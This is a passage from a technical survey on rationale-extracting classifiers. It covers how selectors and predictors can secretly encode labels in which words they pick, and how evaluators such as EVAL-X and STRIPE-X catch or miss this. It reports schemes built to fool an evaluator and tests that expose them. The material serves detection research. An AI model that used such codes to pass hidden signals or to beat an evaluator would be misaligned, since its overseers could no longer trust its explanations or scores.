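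Accuracy dropped much less on the generated datasets. INVASE lost between 1.8 and 4.5 points, and on one dataset L2X scored 1.3 points higher with EVAL-X than with its own predictor. Selectors that often hid the deciding feature therefore showed little or no drop in accuracy.

None of these experiments used text. The text results come from Hsia and colleagues, who deliberately built codes to fool the evaluator, and from Puli and colleagues, who examined words chosen by a language model. Neither group ran EVAL-X on a jointly trained selector for ordinary documents. Holvoet's fact-checking experiments compared two predictors on such a selector, but her second predictor had been trained on full texts.

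### Short rationales are unfamiliar too

EVAL-X's training inputs can be much longer than the rationales it evaluates, which is a bigger practical problem for text than the proof suggests. If each of a review's 200 tokens is kept with a probability of one half, the training fragments contain 100 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A rationale may contain only ten. The probability that a random mask keeps ten tokens or fewer is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the evaluator will never train on an input that sparse.

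The proof still holds, because every mask has a probability above zero. But all the masks that keep ten tokens or fewer together contribute almost nothing to the objective, so an evaluator could answer at random on them without measurably increasing its loss. It therefore extrapolates from long rationales to short ones, which is a milder form of the problem with a predictor trained on full texts.

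The proof also suggests a remedy, because it requires the masks to be independent of the text and the label, and every relevant mask to be possible, but not all masks to be equally likely. A developer could first draw the share of tokens to keep, for example between 2% and 100%, and then draw a mask that keeps that share. Puli and colleagues train their evaluator only on masks that the explanation method can produce, drawn uniformly. If the method always selects ten tokens, the evaluator trains on random sets of ten.

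An evaluator that predicts badly from short inputs can also give a bad selector a good score. Puli and colleagues construct an extreme case with four inputs, in which the label depends only on the second and third and the other two are noise. Suppose a badly trained evaluator always predicts 1 from the first input alone and 0 from the fourth alone. A selector that reads all four inputs can then show the evaluator only the first when the label is 1 and only the fourth when it is 0. The selector gets a perfect score while showing only noise, because the evaluator's errors let it encode the label in its choice of input.

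### Two codes that EVAL-X does not flag

Hsia and colleagues designed two selectors that encode the label and still score well under EVAL-X. In both, an ordinary BERT classifier predicts the label from the full review, and the selector then uses only that label to choose the tokens. They count an encoding as detected if the evaluator's accuracy or AUROC is more than ten points below the model's. They chose this cutoff themselves, since Jethani and colleagues mention only a sharp decline.

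The first scheme ranks tokens by how strongly they go with a label. For each token in the training reviews, the researchers compare how often it occurs under one label with how often it occurs under the other:

$$\text{ratio}(t)=\frac{\text{frequency of }t\text{ in reviews labelled }\hat y}{\text{frequency of }t\text{ in reviews with the other label}}$$

Here ŷ is the label that the classifier predicted. The selector passes on the k tokens in the review with the highest ratios. For "The plot drags but the acting is superb.", it might choose "superb" if the predicted label is positive and "drags" if it is negative. This is very similar to the disguised black box of Zheng and colleagues, which picked sentiment words to fit a prediction.

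The classifier labelled 92.5% of the film reviews correctly, so the cutoff was 82.5%. The table shows the average accuracy of five evaluators that differed only in random seed, with the reported spread.

| Tokens selected | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% ± 6.4 |
| 5 | 77.6% ± 6.5 |
| 10 | 83.7% ± 5.4 |
| 20 | 89.4% ± 2.6 |
| 50 | 91.7% ± 1.2 |
| 100 | 92.4% ± 0.2 |

At ten tokens, the average is only 1.2 points above the cutoff and the spread is 5.4, so some evaluators may well have flagged the code. The result is clear from 20 tokens on. The wide spread for short selections also fits the weakness described above, since the same evaluators agree on 100 tokens but disagree on one or five.

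The scheme works because the evaluator checks whether the selected words support the label, and they do. It can't check whether the selector left out equally strong words for the opposite label. Almost any long review contains some praise and some criticism, so a selector that has already picked a label can nearly always find ten tokens to support it.

The second scheme uses the evaluator itself. A selector with access to the evaluator's weights can try the tokens in a review one by one until one makes the evaluator output the desired label. The evaluator's accuracy then exactly equals the classifier's, with a single token per review. For the case where the selector lacks the weights, Hsia and colleagues trained four evaluators of their own and combined their votes. This is easy because the training procedure is public and needs only the ordinary training data.

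With one token per review, the model's accuracy was 89.0% and the real evaluator's was 84.0%, a drop of only five points. The drop was 12.5 points with ten tokens, enough to be flagged, and 9.5 with 50. Training the evaluator better wouldn't entirely close this loophole, because even a perfect evaluator would lean towards "positive" for "superb" and "negative" for "drags", and the selector needs only one token of each kind.

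Hsia and colleagues conclude that EVAL-X is unsuitable as a benchmark, since people could raise their scores without improving any explanation. It can still be useful for checking a model whose developers never tried to game it. Joint training adapts the selector to its own predictor, not to the evaluator, so there is no reason to expect a code based on full stops or word counts to work with the evaluator too. This protection weakens once developers start choosing among models by their EVAL-X scores.

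### A penalty for information in the choice

Puli and colleagues distinguish weak and strong detectors of encoding. A weak detector gives its best score only to selectors that don't encode. A strong detector scores every selector that doesn't encode above every selector that does. They prove that EVAL-X, scored by average log-probability, is a weak detector but not a strong one. The removal tests are not even weak detectors, because they give their best score to the selector in the coin-toss model, which encodes.

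The proof for weak detection starts from the best score. A selector can reach this score only if its words predict the label as well as the full text does. In that case, the rest of the text adds no information about the label beyond what those words provide, and neither does the selector's choice of words, because it depends on that text.

This seems to contradict Hsia and colleagues, who describe their encoding schemes as achieving optimal scores, but the two papers use different measures. Hsia and colleagues use accuracy and AUROC, and an evaluator that is 60% sure of the right label counts as correct, as does one that is 99% sure. The theorem uses log-probabilities, which are higher when the evaluator is more confident in the right label.

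Weak detection gives little protection when rationales have to be short. Few texts can be reduced to ten tokens without losing information about the label, so no selector reaches the best score, and the theorem doesn't determine how the others rank. In the coin-toss model, a selector that may show only one bit scores at most −0.44, which is achieved by an encoding selector that shows the relevant bit and hides the coin toss. Always showing bit a scores −0.61, and always showing the coin toss scores −0.69. Searching for the best one-bit selector with EVAL-X would therefore lead to an encoding one.

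To get a strong detector, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty. Their definition of encoding, given earlier, asks whether the fact that the selector chose exactly these positions (E_v = 1) says more about the label than the words there do. Mutual information measures how much more:

$$\phi=\mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\big[I(E_v;y\mid x_v=a)\big]\qquad\qquad \text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\phi$$

They call φ the ENCODE-METER. It is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode. The penalty's weight, α, is 20 in all their experiments.

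A selector that doesn't encode can't have a STRIPE-X score below the negative entropy of the label, which is the score for ignoring the text and always predicting the labels' overall frequencies. With two equally common labels, this threshold is −ln 2, or about −0.69. A lower score is therefore a sign of encoding. The table applies the formula to examples from earlier sections, assuming perfect estimates and, for the first two rows, opening words that carry no information about the label.

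| Selector | EVAL-X | φ | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first word | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Counting model, 90% accurate | −0.69 | 0.368 | −8.05 |
| Coin-toss model, relevant bit only | −0.44 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Strongest-word rule, where it picks "drags" | −0.55 | 0.074 | −2.04 |

EVAL-X can't separate the counting model from a selector that always shows the first word, but STRIPE-X gives them very different scores. The last row shows a drawback of STRIPE-X. The strongest-word rule encodes only mildly, yet it scores much worse than always showing an uninformative first word. Any strong detector has to rank them this way. This ranking is useful for deciding whether a selector encodes, but someone choosing between two imperfect explanations may prefer the one that includes "drags".

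The theorem also allows α to depend on the selectors being compared, and detecting a selector that encodes the label very weakly requires a very large α. With α fixed at 20, a selector with an EVAL-X score of −0.44 falls below the threshold only if φ is greater than about 0.013. Raising α would detect weaker encoding, but it would also magnify any error in the estimate of φ and could push a selector that doesn't encode the label below the threshold.

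Estimating φ requires another network. It receives the words at some positions and predicts whether the selector chose exactly those positions, once when also given the label and once without it. If the label improves the prediction, the choice and the label are connected beyond what the words explain. Puli and colleagues also describe an alternative that doesn't need a new network for every selector. A generative model fills in the hidden part of the input in many ways, and the selector runs again on each version.

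### Experiments with STRIPE-X

Puli and colleagues first tested the scores on generated data with five inputs, two of them pure noise. They built three selectors that encode the label. The first signals the label by which noise input it shows. The second shows the single input that best supports a prediction already made. The third shows the relevant input but hides the one that determines its relevance. Under EVAL-X, the third selector scored about −0.4, higher than the −0.6 for a selector that always shows the same input. Under STRIPE-X, all three scored below −0.69.

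They repeated the test with photographs. Each image consists of four patches, two showing colours and two showing a cat or a dog. The colour of the upper left patch decides which of the two animals determines the label. Higher is better in every column of the table.

| Selector | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
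| Always the lower right patch | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position signals the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Patch chosen to fit a verdict | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Relevant animal without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

The removal form of ROAR penalized the position code, which leaves the real evidence in place, but it gave the other two encoding selectors the same score as the best explanation. EVAL-X ranked those two above the fixed patch. STRIPE-X ranked all three encoding selectors last. The selector in the first row doesn't encode, so φ should be zero and the last two scores should be equal, but they differ by 0.04 because of estimation error.

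The text experiment used the two-adjective reviews described earlier, for which Llama 3 usually failed to list the sentence that determined which adjective applied to the film. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69, so STRIPE-X detected the encoding without any information about how Llama 3 chose the words.

These reviews follow two fixed templates, which makes the estimate much easier. The adjectives are always in the same places, the model makes only a few different selections, and Puli and colleagues computed the score for the five most common ones. In an ordinary review of 200 tokens, there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten. Nearly every selection would occur only once, so one could hardly ever tell from the data whether the selector makes the same choice in another text with the same words in those places. The generative method might help, but it would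 need a model that can fill in the 190 missing tokens realistically.

### Other reasons for a gap

With perfect predictors, a gap would have an exact meaning. The selector's partner would output the label's probability given the words and the choice, and the evaluator would output its probability given the words alone. The average difference between their log-probabilities would then be

$$\mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y\mid x_v=a,\,E_v=1)\,\big\|\,P(y\mid x_v=a)\big)\Big]$$

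KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are the same. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) states the same requirement in terms of two masks. If a random mask and the selector's mask show the same values in the same places, both should lead to the same prediction. If the predictions differ, the selector has leaked information about the label.

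This ideal gap can appear even when the networks share no strange signal. The strongest-word rule uses no such signal, but it still produces a gap of 0.05 in log-probability where it picks "drags". Oosterhuis and colleagues show that a selector avoids leakage entirely only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the selected values. Few people explaining a label would choose words that way, because they'd want to compare a word with the rest of the text before deciding that it matters.

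With real predictors, the partner may also outperform the evaluator for other reasons. The evaluator must handle every possible fragment, while the partner only handles the kind its selector produces, so a network of the same size may do the partner's easier task better. The evaluator may have trained on much longer fragments, as described above. The two may also receive the words in different forms, for instance if the model deletes hidden tokens but the evaluator was trained with placeholders.

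A gap can also arise when the selector adapts to its predictor's errors. In the digit experiments, Jethani and colleagues tested REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random masks, as the evaluator does, and so has no opportunity to learn a code. Its accuracy still fell from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X. A likely explanation is that the selector chose pixels that suited its own predictor's errors but not the evaluator's. A drop of seven points on a similar task is therefore weak evidence of a code, while L2X's drop of almost 85 points is very strong evidence.

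Developers can estimate how much of an accuracy gap is due to the evaluator by testing it on a selection that can't encode the label. For a model that selects ten tokens, they could take the same ten positions in every review, train a new predictor on those fragments and compare its accuracy with the evaluator's. The positions never vary, so the new predictor has no code to learn, and any difference in accuracy must come from the evaluator's training. If the evaluator is six points worse than the new predictor on these fragments and seven points worse than the model's own predictor on the model's rationales, the seven-point gap is weak evidence that the selector encodes the label.

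## Testing the selection apart from the words

A gap between two predictors suggests that a rationale contains a code, but it doesn't show what the code is. To find out, developers can keep one property of the selection, such as the number of tokens, and destroy another, such as their positions. If the label can still be recovered, some remaining property must encode it. The most drastic version of this test discards every word and keeps the mask.

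### Predicting the decision without the words

Jacovi and Goldberg ran this test on the model of Lei and colleagues, the HardKuma model of Bastings and colleagues, and FRESH. They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one entry at a time, to predict the label the model had returned from only the zeros and ones of each mask.

In a second experiment, a small network received ten numbers about each rationale: its length, capital letters, commas, full stops, dashes, escape characters, ampersands, stars and two kinds of bracket. For comparison, another classifier received the same ten numbers computed from the full text. The table shows how often each classifier predicted the model's decision.

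| Model and data | Chance | Mask alone | Counts in the rationale | Counts in the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, IMDB film reviews | 50% | 69.11% | 57.83% | 51.22% |
| Lei and colleagues, product reviews | 50% | 60.75% | 60.4% | 56.41% |
| Lei and colleagues, AGNews (four topics) | 25% | 41.4% | 46.83% | 41.39% |
| Lei and colleagues, Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 33.33% | 33.45% | – | – |
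| Bastings and colleagues, AGNews | 25% | 42.4% | 47.69% | 41.39% |
| FRESH, IMDB film reviews | 50% | 54.23% | 52.46% | 51.22% |
| FRESH, product reviews | 50% | 58.38% | 57.7% | 56.41% |
| FRESH, Evidence Inference | 33.33% | 38.88% | – | – |

The highest figure in the mask column, 69.11%, is far below the 100% that a good mask-only classifier would reach in the counting model, where the number of ones in the mask fixes the predictor's decision. If the decisions on IMDB are evenly split and the classifier errs equally often in both directions, its output carries about 0.11 bits of information about the decision, out of a possible 1. Either the predictor mostly used something else, or the recurrent network missed part of the code in the mask.

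On IMDB, the mask-only classifier probably gets more information from the arrangement of the selected tokens than from how many there are. The ten numbers include the rationale's length, yet they gave only 57.83%.

The FRESH results make the others harder to interpret. FRESH's extractor never adapts to its predictor, so the two can't develop a shared code. Yet its masks predicted 58.38% of the decisions on product reviews, almost as many as the masks of the jointly trained model. Some of the signal in the table must therefore come from something other than such a code.

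### Is chance the right baseline?

The chance figures hold only if a model returns every label equally often, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't report whether theirs did. If a model labeled 65% of reviews positive, a classifier could ignore the mask, always predict "positive" and be right 65% of the time.

The model's error rate limits how lopsided its decisions can be. Suppose the data contain K equally common labels and the model gets a share e of the texts wrong. The most common decision then consists of at most all the texts that really have that label plus all the errors:

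$$\text{largest share}\;\le\;\frac{1}{K}+e$$

Half of the IMDB reviews are positive. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) trained a model of Lei and colleagues' type on IMDB and measured an accuracy of 86.99%. Even if every error were a negative review labeled positive, the model would have labeled only 63.01% of the reviews positive. Imbalance alone could explain the 69.11% only if the model that Jacovi and Goldberg tested had an error rate of at least 19.11%. That seems unlikely, so the IMDB result probably reflects a real signal in the mask.

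The AGNews result for the HardKuma model is less secure. Jacovi and Goldberg list this model with about three times the errors of a comparable network that reads full articles. If that network got 8% wrong, the HardKuma model got about 24% wrong, and its most common topic could make up as much as 49% of its decisions, more than the 42.4% in the table. It would be strange for the errors to concentrate in one topic like this, but the published figures don't exclude it. Under the same assumption, the model of Lei and colleagues would get about 11% wrong, and its most common topic could make up at most 36% of its decisions, less than the 41.4% in the table.

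Text length is another possible source, because a classifier that reads one mask entry per token also receives the text's length. On AGNews, the ten counts from the full text predicted 41.39% of the decisions without any selection, which is about what the masks achieved. Those counts include punctuation and capital letters, so length may explain only part of the figure. Training the mask-only classifier on all-zero masks would show how much length contributes.

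On Evidence Inference, the accuracy of 33.45% doesn't suggest that Lei and colleagues' model encodes the label in its selection, because always guessing the most common of the three decisions would be right at least a third of the time.

### Altering the selection before the predictor reads it

The mask-only results don't prove that the predictor uses the signal, as Jacovi and Goldberg caution. To test that, a developer has to change the signal and see whether the output changes too. The selector runs as usual, a program alters the selection, and the trained predictor labels the result without further training. Six alterations cover most of the known codes:

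1. **Close the gaps.** Delete the placeholders, so that the selected tokens stand side by side at the start of the input.
2. **Permute the tokens.** Keep the mask, but shuffle the selected tokens among the selected positions.
3. **Equalise the number.** Drop random tokens until every rationale is as short as the shortest one.
4. **Transplant a mask.** Apply the mask of one text to another text of the same length. The model may have given the donor the same label or a different one.
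5. **Swap punctuation marks.** Turn full stops into commas and commas into full stops.
6. **Select at random.** Replace the selection with the same number of random tokens from the same text.

No one appears to have published results from running this set of alterations on a trained select-then-predict model for text. The entries in the next table follow from the definitions of the codes and assume a model that marks hidden positions with placeholders. "Kept" means the predictor can still decode the selector's label, "lost" means it can't, and "reversed" means it decodes the opposite label.

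| Code | Gaps closed | Tokens permuted | Number equalised | Mask from the other label | Punctuation swapped | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (first or last word) | Mostly lost | Kept | Kept | Reversed | Kept | Lost |
| Count (one word or two) | Kept | Kept | Lost | Reversed | Kept | Kept |
| Punctuation (full stop or comma) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost | Reversed | Lost |
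| Order ("the" before or after "a") | Kept | Lost | Kept | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Vocabulary split | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Default class | Kept | Kept | Kept | Mostly the default | Kept | Mostly the default |
| No code, words that suit the label | Kept | Mostly kept | Mostly kept | Mostly lost | Kept | Mostly lost |

The counting model is an example of how to read a row. It labels 900 of 1,000 film reviews correctly by passing on one opening word for "positive" and two for "negative". Closing the gaps changes nothing, because the opening words are already adjacent. Permuting turns "The plot" into "plot The", which is still two words. Swapping punctuation marks or choosing random words also keeps the count the same, so the model still gets 900 right after each of these changes.

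When the program cuts every rationale to one word, the predictor predicts "positive" 1,000 times and is right 500 times. Using a mask from a review with the other label instead reverses every original decision, so 100 are correct.

Unlike in most tests, unchanged accuracy is the suspicious result when words are selected at random. A predictor that relies on the words should do badly when given only one or two random ones. If it still labels 90% of the reviews correctly, the words can't explain its accuracy.

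Transplants give the clearest measure of a code in the mask. A developer applies masks from positive and negative donors to the same set of texts and compares how often the predictor then answers "positive":

$$\tau=P(\text{"positive"}\mid\text{positive donor})-P(\text{"positive"}\mid\text{negative donor})$$

In the counting model τ is 1, because the donor determines every answer. If the predictor uses only the words, τ should be close to zero, because the words come from the recipients, which are the same in both cases. It may not be exactly zero. If positive donors tend to have selections near the end, and reviewers tend to end politely whatever their opinion, the positive masks will select slightly kinder words.

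The vocabulary split is harder to detect because only the transplanted mask and the random selection disrupt it, and both also disrupt real evidence. A more specific test would replace each selected word that is equally common in both classes with another such word, such as "plot" with "acting". This would often change the answer of a predictor that relied on the split, but rarely that of one that relied on the words' meaning.

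The last row covers both honest evidence and the dominant selector, and these alterations can't separate the two. They also can't separate honest evidence from the scheme in which Hsia and colleagues chose the words most typical of the predicted label. Those words should still indicate the label after permutation and with equal lengths, because each one does so on its own.

### Editing the words that stay hidden

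The reverse procedure tests the selector instead of the predictor. The developer keeps the selected words, edits the hidden ones and runs the selector again. Under Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition for avoiding leakage, a single edit that changes the selection's probability proves that the selector leaks.

Their smallest illustration has two independent inputs, each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum:

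| First input | Second input | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The first input, 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | The second input, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | The second input, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

One of two independent numbers is not enough to determine their sum, but this selector lets the predictor get every case right. Changing the hidden first input in the second row from 0 to 1 exposes the encoding. The selector then shows the first input instead of the second, even though the second input has not changed.

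Most trained selectors would probably fail this test. When Zheng and colleagues replaced a word with a synonym, most changes in the HardKuma model's selections involved words other than the replaced one. If the replaced word was hidden, such a change is leakage by this standard, but it may leak information only about the hidden word, not the label. The test is therefore better for proving that a selector depends on hidden words than for finding a Trojan.

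### What related experiments have found

Several researchers have shuffled or exchanged explanations, though mostly ones written by language models. In *Biological Reasoning-Informed Regression for Interpretable Regulatory DNA Activity Prediction* (2026), a model predicts the activity of a DNA sequence using a written rationale. Pairing the rationales with the wrong test sequences reduced the correlation between predicted and measured activity in one cell type from 0.8246 to 0.0198. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) paired rationales with random claims in artificial data with eight possible states. Accuracy fell to between 7.8% and 17.2%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

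Both works conclude that their models rely on the rationale, and the drops in accuracy support this, but they would not rule out a code. If the counting model received each rationale from a randomly chosen review, its accuracy would also fall to 50%, because the number of words would come from that other review too. The transplant described above moves only the mask, so it separates a word's position from its content.

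Permutation has given ambiguous results. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) shuffled all the words in two facts that language models needed to answer a question, and their performance hardly changed. The models may have relied on overlapping words instead of the facts' meaning, but the paper notes that they might also be able to restore the order internally. So a predictor unaffected by shuffling is not necessarily using a code.

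Treviso and Martins build two of the alterations into their design. Their explainer sends its selected words as a bag of words, without order or positions, to a simple linear classifier they call the layperson. When they train the explainer and the layperson together, they also ban stopwords such as "the" to keep the two from converging on a trivial protocol.

This removes position and order codes, but a linear classifier can still count the selected words. If it gives every word a weight of −2, sums the weights and adds 3, one word scores 1 and two words score −1, whatever the words are. Averaging the weights instead of summing them would prevent this.

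Hsia and colleagues tested random selection with ordinary classifiers on film reviews. A random tenth of the tokens had a sufficiency of −0.06 (higher is better in their version), which beat the −0.11 for tokens chosen by attention weights. It also beat the −0.08 for tokens chosen by integrated gradients, a method that scores inputs by how the output responds to them. A tenth of a long review contains many words, and some are likely to be evidence. Random selection is therefore a useful test for rationales of a few tokens but a weak one for long rationales, where even a predictor that uses the words as evidence may give the same answer.

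### Filling the gaps instead of closing them

When the gaps are closed, a predictor trained only on inputs with placeholders may fail because the format is new, even if it never relied on a code. The alternative is to fill the hidden positions with plausible content, so that the predictor can't tell which parts are original.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, did this for images. They trained a small network to detect filled-in pixels, and it made almost no mistakes when the filling was one fixed colour. They then replaced each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which made detection much harder.

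The filling also changed how explanation methods ranked. A good method should do well both when the most important pixels are removed first and when the least important are removed first. With the fixed colour, the rankings from these two tests were unrelated (a correlation of −0.01). With the blended filling, the correlation rose to 0.61, which suggests that the shape of the removed area had distorted the earlier rankings.

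Filling does not completely remove the mask's influence. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that merely blurring or coarsening the importance maps still lowered the measured accuracy in most comparisons. *Hide&Seek* (2026), a feature-selection method, mixes each feature with a random replacement value because a jointly trained selector and predictor can exploit fixed replacement values.

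Gaps in text are harder to fill than gaps in images, because a hidden pixel usually has a similar colour to its neighbours, but the words around a hidden word don't determine it. A program that fills the gap in "The plot ___" with "shines" adds evidence that wasn't in the review.

### False alarms from honest selectors

A mask can predict the label even when no selector has been trained to send a signal. Rong and colleagues took masks from standard methods that explain an already trained image classifier, then trained a new network on the masks alone. Its accuracy on ten kinds of object reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. The masks probably revealed the object's outline, along with some information about the classifier's decision. This accuracy is much further above chance than 69.11% on IMDB, although no selector had adapted to a predictor, so high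 mask-only accuracy can't by itself show that two networks have learned a shared code.

Rong and colleagues also describe a task in which the label is whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, and its position reveals the label because the position is the evidence.

Reviews can have a similar pattern. Suppose 70% of positive reviews state their verdict in the last sentence, but only 40% of negative ones do, because unhappy customers complain from the start. Even if the selector always picks the verdict, a mask-only classifier that predicts "positive" whenever the selection is in the last sentence would be right about 70% of positive reviews and 60% of negative ones, or 65% overall. To check whether the predictor relies on position, a developer can move the selected words to the same positions in every text before the predictor receives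 them. A predictor that uses the words themselves should still recognise "superb" in the middle of the input, but one that relies on a position code would lose the signal. The developer can also run the mask-only classifier on the words that human annotators marked. If their masks predict the label just as well, the pattern comes from how people write reviews.

A selector can produce such masks without meeting Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding. One example is the selector that passes on everything up to the first sentiment word. If that word comes sooner in positive reviews, the length of the selection predicts the label.

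Rationale length can also differ between classes for good reasons. Praise may fit into "superb", while a complaint may need "ran out of ideas halfway through". Cutting every rationale to one word would keep "superb" but might leave only "ran" from the complaint. Even a predictor that relies on the words' meaning would then fail mostly on negative reviews, just as the counting model does. Adding words is a better control than removing them. If the program adds "the" to "superb", a predictor that relies on meaning should still answer "positive", whereas the counting model would switch to "negative".

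Permutation can destroy meaning that depends on word order. "Good, not dull" and "dull, not good" contain the same words. One control is to shuffle larger pieces. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) cuts written rationales into blocks of n words and shuffles the blocks, keeping the order within each. It then measures how much of the lost accuracy returns:

$$GR(n)=\frac{\text{Acc}(n)-\text{Acc}(WS)}{\text{Acc}(SS)-\text{Acc}(WS)}$$

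WS means shuffling single words, and SS means shuffling whole sentences. For a selected rationale, a developer could instead shuffle whole phrases, which would keep "not good" together. If accuracy recovers, the predictor probably relied on the phrases and not on a code in the token order.

The importance of word order also depends on the task. On full IMDB reviews, Treviso and Martins measured an accuracy of 88.96% for a linear bag-of-words classifier and 91.79% for a recurrent network. On Yelp reviews, the accuracies were 68.78% and 75.80%. These gaps are only a rough guide to the effect of word order, because the two classifiers also differ in other ways. Still, a drop of a few points after permuting the tokens is no reason to suspect that the selection encodes the label.

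An independent predictor such as EVAL-X can serve as a control for all of these alterations. The developer alters the rationales in the same way for the selector's partner and the independent predictor, then subtracts the independent predictor's loss of accuracy from the partner's. In the counting model, equalising the number lowers the partner's accuracy from 90% to 50%, while the independent predictor stays at 50%, so the difference is 40 points. If the partner fell from 85% to 75% and the independent predictor from 82% to 73%, the difference would be one point, and the drop would reflect the missing words.

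## Training methods that remove the code

If a trained model uses a code, training it again with the same objective may produce another one. Some methods therefore train an extra predictor on the unselected words, or penalize differences between the predictions from the rationale and from the full text. Others change what the predictor learns from, what it receives or what the selector can read.

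### Train the predictor on random masks

The counting code works because the predictor trains on rationales in which a single word means "positive". Jethani and colleagues prevent this with a method called REAL-X, which trains the predictor on randomly masked texts, as EVAL-X does. The predictor's weights θ maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{r_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid r\odot x)\big]$$

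The selector's weights β maximize the usual objective, but this objective no longer adjusts θ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q_\beta(m\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid m\odot x)-\lambda\lVert m\rVert_0\big]$$

For each small batch of texts, the program flips a coin for every token to make the predictor's masks, and draws separate masks from the selector. It then updates the predictor on the randomly masked texts and the selector on its own selections. Fully training the predictor before starting on the selector worked about as well.

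The random masks don't depend on the label, so the predictor sees "The" from both positive and negative reviews. If half of the reviews that begin with "The" are positive, the predictor outputs 0.5, and the selector gains nothing by selecting "The" to signal a label. Position codes, punctuation codes and vocabulary splits fail for the same reason. A code that relies on a default class can survive if one label is more common. If 70% of all reviews are positive, the predictor outputs "positive" for an uninformative selection, and the selector can get that label by leaving out "drags".

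On handwritten digits, REAL-X's accuracy fell by seven points when measured with EVAL-X, from 93.8% to 86.7%. BASE-X, which uses the same optimization but trains its two parts jointly, lost 36 points. However, EVAL-X is not an independent test of REAL-X, because it is trained in the same way as REAL-X's predictor and may share its errors.

The chest X-rays provide a more independent check. Two radiologists ranked the methods by whether the selected patches were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart, with 1 as the best rank. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57.

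On the three generated datasets, REAL-X always selected the feature that decides which others matter, while the jointly trained models often left it out. But between 2.6% and 10.7% of the features that REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.1% to 3.1% for INVASE and BASE-X. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to requiring the predictor to work with random selections. L2X did worse, at 19% to 22%. REAL-X's accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points lower than INVASE's.

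None of these experiments used text. Selecting tokens by coin flip produces fragments much longer than a typical rationale, so a REAL-X predictor for text would need random masks that keep fewer tokens, as an EVAL-X evaluator does.

Even when the predictor has learned no code, the selector can exploit it by classifying the review itself and passing on "superb" or "drags", whichever fits the label it predicts. The selector's objective still rewards this, and Hsia and colleagues used this kind of selection to game EVAL-X.

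Oosterhuis and colleagues found that REAL-X leaks information. They generated data with ten binary features, grouped in five pairs, where the label is the square of the number of pairs in which both features are 1. The dataset is small enough that they could approximate the lowest error a selector can reach without leakage for a given number of features. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all had errors below this limit.

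The figures don't show how REAL-X did it, but arithmetic shows one possibility. With nothing revealed, the average label is 2.5. If the selector reveals a 0 from each of two pairs, a predictor that uses only the revealed values lowers its estimate to 1.125. The label could still be 0, 1, 4 or 9. But a selector with access to all ten features can reveal exactly two zeros when the label is 1, which brings the estimate close to the correct label.

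### Penalize disagreement with another predictor

Holvoet keeps joint training but adds a penalty, which she calls the unfaithfulness loss. A model that has trained on full texts reads the same rationales as the selector's partner, and its weights stay fixed. For a batch of n texts the penalty is

$$L_u=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-z_i^{*})^2$$

Here z is the partner's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability, and z* is the fixed model's logit.

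The counting code shows how this changes the incentives. Suppose each network outputs a single logit and the selector classifies 90% of reviews correctly. If the partner decodes the count and gives the decoded label a probability of 0.9, its logit is 2.2, while the fixed model guesses, with a logit of 0. Decoding lowers the average prediction loss from 0.69 to 0.33 but adds a penalty of 4.8. The partner's total loss is lowest, at 0.66, when it gives the decoded label a probability of about 0.54. If the selector instead passes on evidence that makes both networks 80% confident, and they are right 80% of the time, the total loss is 0.50.

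Training therefore favours the evidence, but the penalty does not rule out the code. A partner that assigns "positive" a probability of 0.54 still labels 90% of the reviews correctly. If training starts near a code and never finds good evidence, it could end there.

Holvoet trained five models with this loss at each rationale length on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. The table compares them with the seven ordinary models at each length. The mean test accuracies are calculated from her individual runs.

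| Training | Tokens selected | Average degree of unfaithfulness | Mean test accuracy | Share of the claim selected | Overlap with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 2% to 90% | 0.15 |
| With the loss | 10% | 0.08 | 0.74 | 59% to 90% | 0.21 |
| Ordinary | 20% | 0.11 | 0.85 | 4% to 94% | 0.24 |
| With the loss | 20% | 0.03 | 0.86 | 78% to 99% | 0.26 |

The reported average degree of unfaithfulness, 0.08, is slightly too low. The five runs listed in the thesis average 0.10, because one of them still had a value of 0.20. The shorter rationales also reduced accuracy by about five points. The code may have provided some of that lost accuracy.

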